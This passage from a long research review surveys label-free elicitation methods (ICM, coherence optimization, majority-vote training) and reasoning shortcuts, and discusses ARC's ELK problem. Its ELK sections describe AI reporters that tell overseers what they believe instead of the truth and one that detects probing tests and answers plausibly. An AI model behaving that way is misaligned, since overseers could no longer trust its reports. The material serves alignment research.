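CCS linked each question only to its own negation, so almost any pattern of answers across questions could satisfy it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses a much tighter constraint. ICM searches for a set of labels in which a language model can predict each label from all the others, then trains the model on those labels. A mistake about what "true" means would therefore end up in the model itself, not only in an overseer's probe.

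### How the search works

ICM starts with a pretrained model and a list of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems. Each claim needs the label "true" or "false". A set of labelled claims, D, gets the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, ICM takes each claim in turn, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the log probability the model gives to that claim's label. P(D) is the sum of these log probabilities. It is close to zero, its maximum, when the labels follow a pattern that the model can use to predict them, and far below zero when they are haphazard. I(D) counts contradictions, and α, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

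Under the simple rules against contradiction, two different answers to the same problem can't both be labeled true, and two chatbot responses can't each be labeled better than the other. The rules mainly exclude empty solutions such as labeling every claim true, which makes every label easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, the search almost always ended in such a solution on the chatbot task, but rarely did on questions about common misconceptions.

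There are far too many possible label sets to check them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, preferably one that is logically related to a labelled claim. It can also return to a claim it has already labelled, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. It gives the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the other labels.
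4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the best score.
5. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on, so that harmful changes become rarer.

Steps 2 to 5 run two to four times per claim on average. ICM then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels.

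### What the labels achieved

Wen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for the mathematics task and the 70-billion-parameter model for the others. The table shows the percentage of test items that the models got right after training on different labels.

| Task | ICM's labels | True or human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 (true) | 75.1 |
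| Judge answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 (true) | 81.9 |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 (true) | 77.0 |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 |

Human annotators labelled only 60% of the blog posts correctly, so ICM brought out an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels. The researchers were sceptical of their results at first, so they repeated the experiments with the true labels removed from the files. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

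The researchers also used ICM with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants.

The researchers tested ICM on a task designed to make it fail. They counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of two, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on ordinary poetic quality could be perfectly coherent, and nothing in the unlabelled poems showed that mentioning the sun was the criterion. The researchers conclude that ICM can bring out only concepts already prominent in the pretrained model, and that people still have to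 check whether the model interprets an instruction as intended.

ICM's labels also worked better for prompting models than labels with the same number of random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, their errors are probably systematic, like those of a misgrounded concept, and harder to average out than random errors.

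In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They confirmed with the original researchers that their settings matched. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the collapse, but they would have needed true labels to identify it.

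Much simpler methods did nearly as well on some tasks. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training the model on its own first answers, after removing contradictions, almost matched training on true labels. On Alpaca, the model shown a single example with a random label scored within one percentage point of the model shown correctly labelled examples. Some of ICM's success may therefore come from showing the model what kind of task it has, which doesn't require an elaborate search for coherence.

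### Five claims and two annotators

A small calculation shows what the ICM score can and cannot distinguish. Suppose the model predicts a missing label by inferring who wrote the others. The annotator is either an expert, who labels claims by whether they are true, or an ordinary person, who labels them by popular belief. The two are equally likely in advance, and each departs from their own standard on 5% of labels.

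| Claim | True labels | Popular labels | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Bulls charge at a red cape because of its colour | False | True | False |
| B. Bulls charge at a red cape because it moves | True | False | True |
| C. People use only a tenth of their brains | False | True | True |
| D. People use virtually all of their brains | True | False | False |
| E. Paris is the capital of France | True | True | True |
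| Contradictions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual predictability | −0.26 | −0.26 | −9.47 |

Suppose the model sees the true labels for every claim except A. The labels for B, C and D are each 19 times as likely to come from the expert as from the ordinary person (0.95 against 0.05), so together they are 6,859 times as likely. The model then predicts "false" for A with a probability of almost exactly 0.95, whose natural logarithm is −0.05. Each of the other four claims gives about the same value when its label is hidden, for a total score of −0.26. The popular labels get the same score, because the same calculation applies with the expert and the ordinary person swapped.

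The mixed labels do much worse. When the model predicts A, two of the visible labels point to the ordinary person and one to the expert, so it gives the actual label a probability of only 0.095. ICM would reject this set, but CCS would not, because any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. However, ICM's score gives no reason to choose the true labels over the popular ones.

The tie depends on both annotators being equally predictable. If the expert made errors only 2% of the time, the true labels would score about −0.10, higher than the popular ones, and their lead would grow with each additional claim. If popular belief were more predictable, its labels would score higher instead. The higher score goes to whichever set of beliefs the pretrained model can predict more reliably.

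### The case for trusting coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give the best reason to expect the truth to win. Their theory covers several ways for a model to improve without outside feedback, including ICM and debate, in which copies of a model argue opposite sides. They show that debate searches for the most coherent set of answers, and that ICM does something closely related. The coherence of a complete set of answers a₁, a₂, … is

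χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The score χ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set of answers. The model predicts each answer from the earlier ones, whereas in ICM it predicts each from all the others. −χ is the number of bits needed to write the answers in a code based on the model's predictions, so coherent answers are ones that compress well.

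The most coherent set of answers can include one that isn't the most probable on its own. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Another 35% put mustard on their burgers, the rest put something else on theirs, and none of these people has mayonnaise with fries. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination. A model could similarly correct a mistaken answer that fitted badly with its other answers.

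The first main theorem assumes that N of the questions, chosen at random, have correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies

|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the N labelled ones| ≤ √[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 10,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 10 percentage points for answers that take 100 bits to describe and at most 32 points for answers that take 1,000 bits. If two sets of answers fit the labels equally well, the more coherent set therefore has the stronger guarantee.

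A second theorem states that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model used to measure coherence has a distribution as close as possible to the one that generates the right answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available, because it has learned from the largest sample. In their view, when nobody supplies labels, the supervision comes from what is already in the pretrained model.

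If they are right, the shortcuts in the driving model are a poor guide to ICM. The stop rule accepts 27 remappings because it tests so little. Coherence under a pretrained model tests each answer against everything the model has learned about which claims go together, including what it learned when pretraining acted as implicit concept supervision. A false claim can look plausible alone but fit badly with claims about related subjects, and each bad fit adds to the number of bits. More questions expose more of these conflicts, and a model that reasons better can find conflicts that a weaker one misses. The model doesn't have to start out right about every question.

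An experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports this argument well. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to advanced mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model that could not follow the mathematics, assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions helped it more in predicting solutions to related problems. The researchers caution that the method may not catch other kinds of deception, because GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request. Errors invented for separate problems also have little in common, unlike a popular misconception, which many people repeat in similar words.

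### What the theory leaves open

Both theorems require correct labels for some questions, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that optimizing coherence alone can achieve the same result when the number of unlabelled questions is right, but they give only an informal argument for this, not a proof. The second theorem concerns a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and they have not compared coherence with other ways of preventing overfitting. The theory also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't affect their joint probability, which is only approximately true of language models.

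The theory's definition of accuracy matters more for misgrounded concepts. An answer counts as accurate if it matches the distribution that generates the data. Pretraining approximates the distribution of what people write, which matches the truth only as far as what they write is true.

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that the most coherent answers could be false, as in a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such answers are less coherent because they contradict the pretraining data, but they leave open whether this always singles out one best set of answers. For the method to succeed, they say, the true answers must take fewer bits than an average set of answers drawn from the model.

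In the example of the bulls and brains, the true labels take 1.4 bits and an average set takes 2.4, so the condition holds. It also holds for the popular labels, which take 1.4 bits too. If the ordinary person is instead nine times as likely as the expert, the true labels take 3.7 bits, the average falls to 1.9, and the condition fails. Coherence then favours the popular labels, which take 0.5 bits. ICM's two scores still both round to −0.26.

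In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B repeatedly re-answered 100 school mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. In the best setup, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate test problems. To reduce the risk that the answers would collapse into a narrow, inaccurate pattern, the researchers drew half the samples using only the starting answers as examples.

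In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 science questions and four emotional ones. After 2,048 rounds, it answered the science questions in the style of the emotional ones, describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues say that they lightly cherry-picked this setup and that it measures style rather than correctness. The experiment still shows that answers can become more coherent by sharing a feature that nobody asked for.

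### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning, a cruder form of label-free consistency training, has produced clearer failures. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This often helps, though, because if a model answers a two-choice question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 31 answers will be correct about 87% of the time.

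If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same sample has a correct majority in about 13% of cases, and with 101 answers this falls to about 2%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes samples that misrepresent the model's usual answer from usual answers that are wrong. More votes make the first error less likely but can't correct the second. Without outside supervision, the second error generally can't be detected, because a firm majority looks the same whether the usual answer is right or wrong.

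Training can then make the error worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the majority answer is wrong, training rewards it and gives correct answers no reward, so the wrong answer gets more votes in the next round. Wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes how training can reinforce a wrong consensus.

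The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Wang and colleagues reported on two benchmarks before and after ordinary majority-vote training. "Collapsed" means training broke down before the end.

| Model | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7 → 62.3 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 → 79.5 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2 → 77.9 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
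| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 → 57.4 | 43.5 → collapsed |

Every model improved on MATH500, so the method can bring out knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, the smallest general-purpose model fell to about the level of guessing among ten options. Wrong majorities probably don't fully explain this drop, because the same model rose to 45.3% with Wang and colleagues' own method, which updates more cautiously when the vote is split.

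On AIME25, a set of competition problems, majority-vote training collapsed for two of the five models. Both had answered less than 1% of the problems correctly before training, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

Majority voting only compares a model's answers to the same question. ICM also uses the relations between questions, so it could reject a wrong answer that won the majority vote if that answer made other labels harder to predict. It would keep the wrong answer if the model made the same kind of mistake across the questions.

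### Training on logical rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) used the training method most like that of the neuro-symbolic models. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, they fine-tuned a language model with Semantic Loss, which Marconato and colleagues had tested on exclusive-or. This loss penalizes the model for breaking a rule, and equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's beliefs satisfy the rule.

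A language model can be trained to follow the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. If the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.8 and "mortal" 0.5, it breaks the rule with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training can reduce this loss by making the model more confident that daffodils are mortal or less confident that they are flowers. Calanzone and colleagues block the second route by adding the known fact that a daffodil is a flower, so that only "mortal" satisfies the rule.

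The experiment measured factual accuracy separately from consistency. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for Llama-2-7B on simple facts about animals, plants and other things. The factual score is an F1 score, like those used for the driving model.

| Training | Factual score | Statement and negation get opposite answers | Beliefs obey "if… then" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
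| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| "If… then" rules with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Training on the negation rule, which includes no facts, made the model more consistent about negations but slightly less accurate. (The paper's text describes the change in accuracy as an improvement, but its table shows a fall.) Training on implications with known facts made the model almost perfectly accurate, but it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. One kind of consistency can therefore improve while accuracy or another kind of consistency does not. Accuracy rose substantially only when the training included facts. Calanzone and colleagues mention reasoning shortcuts as a risk of training a model on invalid rules.

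### When a popular error competes with the truth

TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, comes closest to testing ICM on the problem of the bulls and brains. ICM scored 90.9% with a 70-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the truth usually prevailed over popular belief. With an eight-billion-parameter model, ICM did moderately worse than training on true labels, so the advantage of the truth may depend on how much the model knows.

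Shrivastava and colleagues found that the consistency check in this test leaks information about the right labels, because it groups the answers to a question by whether they are really true. If several answers to one question are all false, the check requires the search to give them the same label, so a model that recognises one of them as false can label the rest. This leak can't account for the whole result, because Wen and colleagues' score fell only moderately when they removed the check.

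TruthfulQA may also be a fairly easy test, because people have corrected many common misconceptions in writing. A pretrained model can learn both the misconception and the correction, and that people call the correction true. An error that nobody has noticed has no written correction to learn from. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that label-free methods may fail where consistent and prominent human beliefs are wrong.

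Canavan and colleagues tested an alternative to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly uses a model's own labels as examples for the next round of labelling. In earlier work, its labels were about as accurate as ICM's. On the politicians' statements, it also followed political leaning more closely than the statements' accuracy. It did better on online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, it was the only label-free method that followed explicitness more closely than toxicity, the more prominent feature.

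Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. All the label-free methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, so a user could not have told from the confidence that "true" had lost its meaning. The study did not test ICM itself or fine-tune any models, and most of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters. Larger models trained with ICM might therefore do better.

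A few outside labels could decide between some of these competing label sets. In the example of the bulls and brains, one trusted label of "false" for the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains rules out the popular set. The mixed sets still score badly, so choosing the most coherent remaining set gets the other labels right. A trusted label for the claim about Paris does not help, because both annotators call it true. This may be why Canavan and colleagues found that adding labels from an easy task to label-free training did not reliably help. The useful labels are those for popular errors, which developers can supply only after someone has recognised the error.

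## Systems whose concepts their overseers cannot label

Overseers who know less than a system will fail to recognise many of its errors and may have no words for some of its concepts. The theory of reasoning shortcuts doesn't yet cover such systems. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues leave open whether foundation models (large pretrained models, including language models) have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. They expect the theory will need to be extended to cover models without a separate concept extractor and inference layer.

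It would also have to cover models whose concepts differ from ours. Correct grounding means that the concept remapping is the identity, which is possible only if the true and reported concepts come from the same list. Suppose a driving system learned the concept "something will block the path within three seconds". This covers some pedestrians, lorries and rolling footballs, but not a person waiting on the kerb, so it is neither a correct version of "pedestrian" nor simply a wrong one. According to the survey, the case of mismatched concept sets is open and unexplored, and would probably allow more shortcuts because the model's rules would also have to differ from the intended ones.

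Language researchers already use "reasoning shortcut" to mean reaching an answer without doing the intermediate reasoning. For example, a model asked in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born may answer "Bloemfontein" because the question mentions the Orange Free State, without working out who the author was. The survey suggests a link to joint reasoning shortcuts, since the concepts may be right and the learned rule wrong, but nobody has worked out that link.

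### The diamond in the vault

In 2021, before the formal work on shortcuts began, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the related problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in *ARC's first technical report*. The core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

ARC's standard example is a vault containing a diamond. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases where they can check the answer. Two kinds of reporter do equally well in this training. A direct translator answers from what the predictor represents about the vault, while a human simulator gives the answer a person watching the camera would give.

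| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that if the training answers contain no mistakes, training does not favor an AI that tells the truth over one that tells people what they believe. Mistakes favor the second kind. If a deceived person's "yes" for the third row enters the training data, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator.

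In neuro-symbolic terms, the reporter is a concept extractor that takes the predictor's state as input, and the checked answers are its concept labels. As in the driving task, labels for some combinations of concepts don't determine how the extractor handles the others, and here nobody can label the missing combination.

The Alignment Research Center invited proposals for training methods that would favor the direct translator. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, but its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each of the main approaches. One approach was to penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state changes only slightly. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, the direct translator gives much the same answers every time, whereas the human simulator suddenly switches to "yes" once the screen goes up between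 two camera frames. The counterexample is that the predictor might represent the world in sentences. Inserting "not" would then barely change its state but greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would change abruptly too.

Another proposal was to train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that a reporter that started out honest would need only small updates to stay honest. ARC replies that a predictor may develop an entirely new way of modelling the world, and that a human simulator is then easier to add than a translator. ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so its counterexamples only have to be possible, and they are not evidence of how often real reporters would fail.

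### Unreported concepts and unformed ones

When the thief fakes the picture, the predictor has the right concept but the human simulator does not report it. In a reasoning shortcut, the right concept may never have formed. For example, if a driving model applies "red light" to both red lights and pedestrians, a perfect translation of its concept would be "something to stop for".

Overseers need a better way of reading the model when it has a concept it doesn't report, and CCS was an attempt at one. If the model never formed the concept, better reading can't help, and developers have to change the model's own training through its rules, data, objective or architecture. Some cases fall in between. The early layers of the driving network may still distinguish people from traffic lights, and a probe there could recover the distinction, although the stop rule doesn't require the network to preserve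 it.

A model can also learn a concept under the wrong name, as the swapped driving model does. Some researchers therefore let a model learn its concepts freely and match them to labels afterwards. Marconato and colleagues warn that this fails if the model has merged concepts that should be separate. In the driving task, swapping the two names repairs one of the 26 shortcuts. Renaming whole combinations, so that "pedestrian only" could become "both", repairs five. The other 21 give the same report for at least two kinds of frame, so renaming cannot separate those frames.

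An overseer may be unable to tell from outside which failure has occurred. A reporter that wrongly answers "yes" may be misreporting what the predictor represents, or it may be accurately reporting an error that the fake picture caused in the predictor.

### Whether many tasks fix the concepts

Unformed concepts should be rare in a capable system, one might object, because it has to predict well across an enormous range of tasks, and a faulty grounding that survives one task will fail at another. The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives this idea an exact form. If T tasks share the same concepts, a remapping α is optimal only if

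β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every task t and every combination g in the training data

Each task adds a condition, so extra tasks can remove shortcuts but never create them. The researchers tested this by training models on three pairs of handwritten digits. The table shows the models' concept scores.

| Trained to predict | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
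| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

Two tasks that each failed to fix the concepts alone fixed them almost completely when used together. But a task removes only the confusions it penalises, as the earlier training set of two pairs (a 4 with a 5, and a 3 with a 2) shows. The second task below is to decide whether the first digit is greater than the second.

| Tasks | Readings that fit | Wrong readings among them |
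|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 59 |
| Sum and "greater than" | 15 | 14 |
| Sum and product | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

In this example, a model can read the 4 as 5 and the 5 as 4 without changing the sum or the product, and it can swap the 3 and the 2 in the same way. The survey's claim that these two tasks leave only the correct reading is therefore wrong. Developers could add any number of other tasks that ignore order, such as finding the larger digit or the gap between the digits, without ruling out these swaps. A single task that depends on order would rule them out. Adding tasks helps only by making it more likely that one of them treats the confused concepts differently.

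In another example, from reinforcement learning, the survey describes a game in which an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door, while avoiding lava. The agent can swap "pickaxe" and "gem" and play just as well. Umili and colleagues found an extremely high number of such shortcuts in commonly used kinds of task specification. The swaps did no harm within a single task but could harm transfer to others.

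A penalty may also apply too rarely to have much effect. If a model learns to recognize digits from pairs labeled only with the larger digit, and all 100 pairs are equally common, the label is 9 for 19 pairs but 0 for only one. That one pair identifies 0 perfectly, but according to the survey, the model should still learn 9 more easily.

The objection is still strong for a predictor. Pretraining penalises many confusions between things that people often describe, and a predictor that treated "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" as the same would wrongly predict what the owner finds on opening the vault. The objection is much weaker for a reporter. If people grade every answer by what they believe, none of the reporter's tasks distinguishes what is true from what convinces the grader. Adding more questions graded this way does not help, just as adding more tasks that ignore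 the order of the digits does not help a model learn that order.

### Whether different learners find the same concepts

A second objection is that some concepts may be so natural that any good learner will find them. If so, a capable system's concepts would match ours, or at least translate into them, without labels.

*Natural Latents* (2025) works out when such a translation is guaranteed. Suppose two cameras watch the same traffic light, and their pictures have nothing else in common. The light's colour can serve as a natural latent, a hidden variable that meets two conditions: either picture alone determines it, and once it is known, neither picture gives any further information about the other. Two learners that describe the pictures in different terms can then translate this variable from one's terms into the other's.

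Such a variable does not always exist. If both cameras also record the weather, one clearly and the other dimly, the colour of the light no longer accounts for everything the pictures share. The second camera's picture does not determine the weather, so there is no exact natural latent. *Natural Latents* finds that interesting ones are usually approximate in practice. "Red light" is a good candidate, but "the user would want this" is a much worse one, because few observations determine it on their own.

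The best-known empirical version of the objection is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. One test uses captioned photographs. For each photograph, it finds the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, then finds the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption, and measures how much the two lists overlap. The overlap grew as models became more capable.

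*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can appear more alike by chance. For some measures, the expected similarity between unrelated representations grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of samples. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the pairing of inputs and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The overlap between lists of nearest neighbors remained, as expected, since chance has little effect on it. With k neighbors, the expected chance overlap is k/(n − 1), or 1% for ten neighbors among 1,001 samples.

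*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations between samples from the distances between them and finds convergence in the relations, including in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the samples. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the tree links shared by the vision and language models they studied join a sample to its nearest neighbor, so comparing trees mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor test.

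Shi and colleagues also question the correction that removed the overall convergence. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from features of each model taken separately. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend with language-model size kept its original direction. They conclude that the question of overall convergence remains open.

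Even full convergence would not rule out the swapped driving model, which could pass these tests perfectly because they compare how models arrange samples without comparing the labels the models give them. Convergence would be better evidence against the red-for-both model, which puts pedestrians and red lights together when other models separate them. But the image-and-text tests use things that people have photographed and captioned, not the concepts that overseers would find hardest to label. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation. It suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks.

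Models with dissimilar internal representations can also make similarly good predictions. Marconato and colleagues cite work by Nielsen and colleagues on such models.

### When there is no human concept to match

If a system's concepts have no human counterparts, it may be unclear what "misgrounded" means. To call a concept misgrounded is to compare it with its name, and the concept of something blocking the path within three seconds had no name until a person described it. On this view, the system divides up the world in an unfamiliar way but makes no error for overseers to find.

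One answer is to judge the concept by what overseers need to do with it. *Constituting What Counts* takes a similar position. It argues that AI systems need not learn one right set of concepts, but that what a model reasons about should remain answerable to what people care about. Let τ be the overseers' translation of the model's concepts c, and let β_u be the rule for a use u, such as deciding whether to brake. The concepts are well grounded for that use if

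β_u(τ(c)) = β_u(g)

in every situation where the overseers will rely on them, with g standing for the relevant facts. This is the condition for several tasks again, with the overseers' uses in place of the training tasks.

A concept can be misgrounded for one purpose and not for another. The three-second concept could be well grounded for deciding when to brake for obstacles but badly grounded for counting the people at a crossing. The red-for-both model is well grounded for ordinary stopping but misgrounded for an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights. An overseer would want to use the word in this way, but somebody then has to list the purposes, and it is easy to miss an important one.

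This definition does not require anyone to know g. When a thief fakes the camera picture, the diamond still has a definite location, and a report that it is on the pedestal is wrong for the purpose of guarding it, even if nobody finds out. Other questions may have no settled answer. If a machine took the diamond apart molecule by molecule and rebuilt it, people might disagree about whether it was still the same diamond. A good reporter should then describe what happened without choosing an answer for them.

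### Training models to disagree

Overseers can look for misgrounded concepts without any concept labels, and they can start before training if the rules are written down. The survey describes a program called countrss, which turns the task into a logical formula and estimates how many shortcuts the task allows. The program needs a list of concepts and rules, so it can't be applied to a language model as a whole.

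Another method is to train several models on the same answers and see where their concepts differ. If the answers and rules determine a concept, every model that answers perfectly must learn it the same way, so a disagreement between such models shows that the answers and rules allow more than one reading of the concept. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. The method, called bears, trains a group of concept extractors, usually five to ten, and averages their outputs.

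Suppose one extractor reports a red light for both pedestrians and red lights, and another reports a pedestrian for both. With either one, the system always stops when it should, so it also does with their average. But for a frame with only a pedestrian, the average gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of one half each, so the user can see that neither label should be trusted. If both extractors recognise green lights correctly, the average still gives them a high probability when they appear.

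If training picked at random from the 27 optimal remappings, five models would give the same report for pedestrian-only frames just once in 81 times. In practice, separately trained models often settle on similar shortcuts. The bears method therefore pushes them apart. It trains the extractors one after another, and extractor t maximises

log-likelihood of the answers + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ average of p₁ to p_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

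The KL term measures how far the new extractor's concept probabilities p_t are from the group's average. H rewards uncertainty about the concepts, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights.

The table gives the calibration error for concepts, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is completely confident but right only 40% of the time has an error of 60%. In MNIST-Half, models add digits from 0 to 4, and the training pairs determine only the meaning of 0. BDD-OIA is the set of real driving frames.

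| Method | MNIST-Half, training sums | MNIST-Half, new sums | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 69% | 87% | 84% |
| Ordinary group of models | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| bears | 37% | 38% | 58% |

On MNIST-Half, bears was correctly uncertain about every digit except 0. The ordinary ensemble, which was not trained to find conflicting concepts that fit the rules, improved much less. The error on real driving frames was still 58%, which is large, so low uncertainty there would be a poor guarantee that the concepts are right.

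People can also use the disagreements to choose which labels to collect. On a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues let a model request labels for the objects it was least certain about. When the model used bears, its concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Without bears, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, as it did when the requests were random.

A language model has no declared list of concepts to compare, so researchers would have to ask several models the same questions about intermediate facts, or match up their internal activity. They would also need models that differ in more than wording. Training several frontier models from scratch is very expensive, and copies fine-tuned from one base model start with the same concepts and mistakes.

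Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. If every model has learned the same popular misconception, they will all be confidently wrong, and their agreement will not trigger a request for the label that could correct them. ARC considered training many reporters and keeping those that agreed with one another, but objected that if training favors human simulators, the simulators will be the ones that agree.

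### Changing a concept or its input

Researchers can also intervene on a concept, either inside the model or through its input. In a neuro-symbolic model, they learn nothing about a concept's grounding by changing it internally. Switching on "red light" in any of the 27 optimal driving models makes the car stop, because they all use the same rule.

Changing the input is more informative. If someone paints the pedestrian out of a frame with no red light, the red-for-both model stops reporting a red light, although no light has changed. This test doesn't require full labels for either version of the frame, but whoever edits the frame must know what they removed.

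Changing a language model's internal activity can at least show what the model uses a concept for. If researchers found a pattern of activity that seems to mean "the tests passed", they could suppress it and see whether the model goes back to check its code. They would also have to vary the real test results to learn whether these activate the pattern. Both steps depend on finding the right pattern first, and the experience with CCS shows how easily a search can find another prominent feature instead.

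One proposal to ARC combined interventions with a reporter. Researchers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer to a question from "yes" to "no", rerun the rest of the predictor's computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that detects the tampering, infers from it what situation is being imagined, and gives plausible answers by responding as a person would in that situation.

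Even without such a trick, this test misses errors that people share with the model. If people believe that bulls charge at a cape because it is red, and the model has learned the same error, changing the cape to white in the model's state will make it predict a calmer bull, as those people expect.

### Using the concept in a new task

A new task can expose a bad concept even when overseers can label only the final answers. On MNIST-Half, the models got at least 90% of the familiar sums right with a concept accuracy of about 43%. On new combinations of the same digits, their concept accuracy hardly changed but almost all their sums were wrong, so checking the sums would have revealed the problem without any digit labels. A poorly chosen task may miss a bad concept, and even the ambulance rule would leave three of the 26 driving shortcuts undetected.

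With a language model, researchers would also have to make sure that the new task uses the same concept. A neuro-symbolic developer can freeze the extractor and attach a new rule to it, but a language model might judge "safe" in one way when reviewing code and in another when planning a delivery route. Researchers could record the model's judgements first and then apply a written rule to them. For example, a company could take an isolated copy of its system, deploy only the changes that a model had marked "safe", and count the failures.

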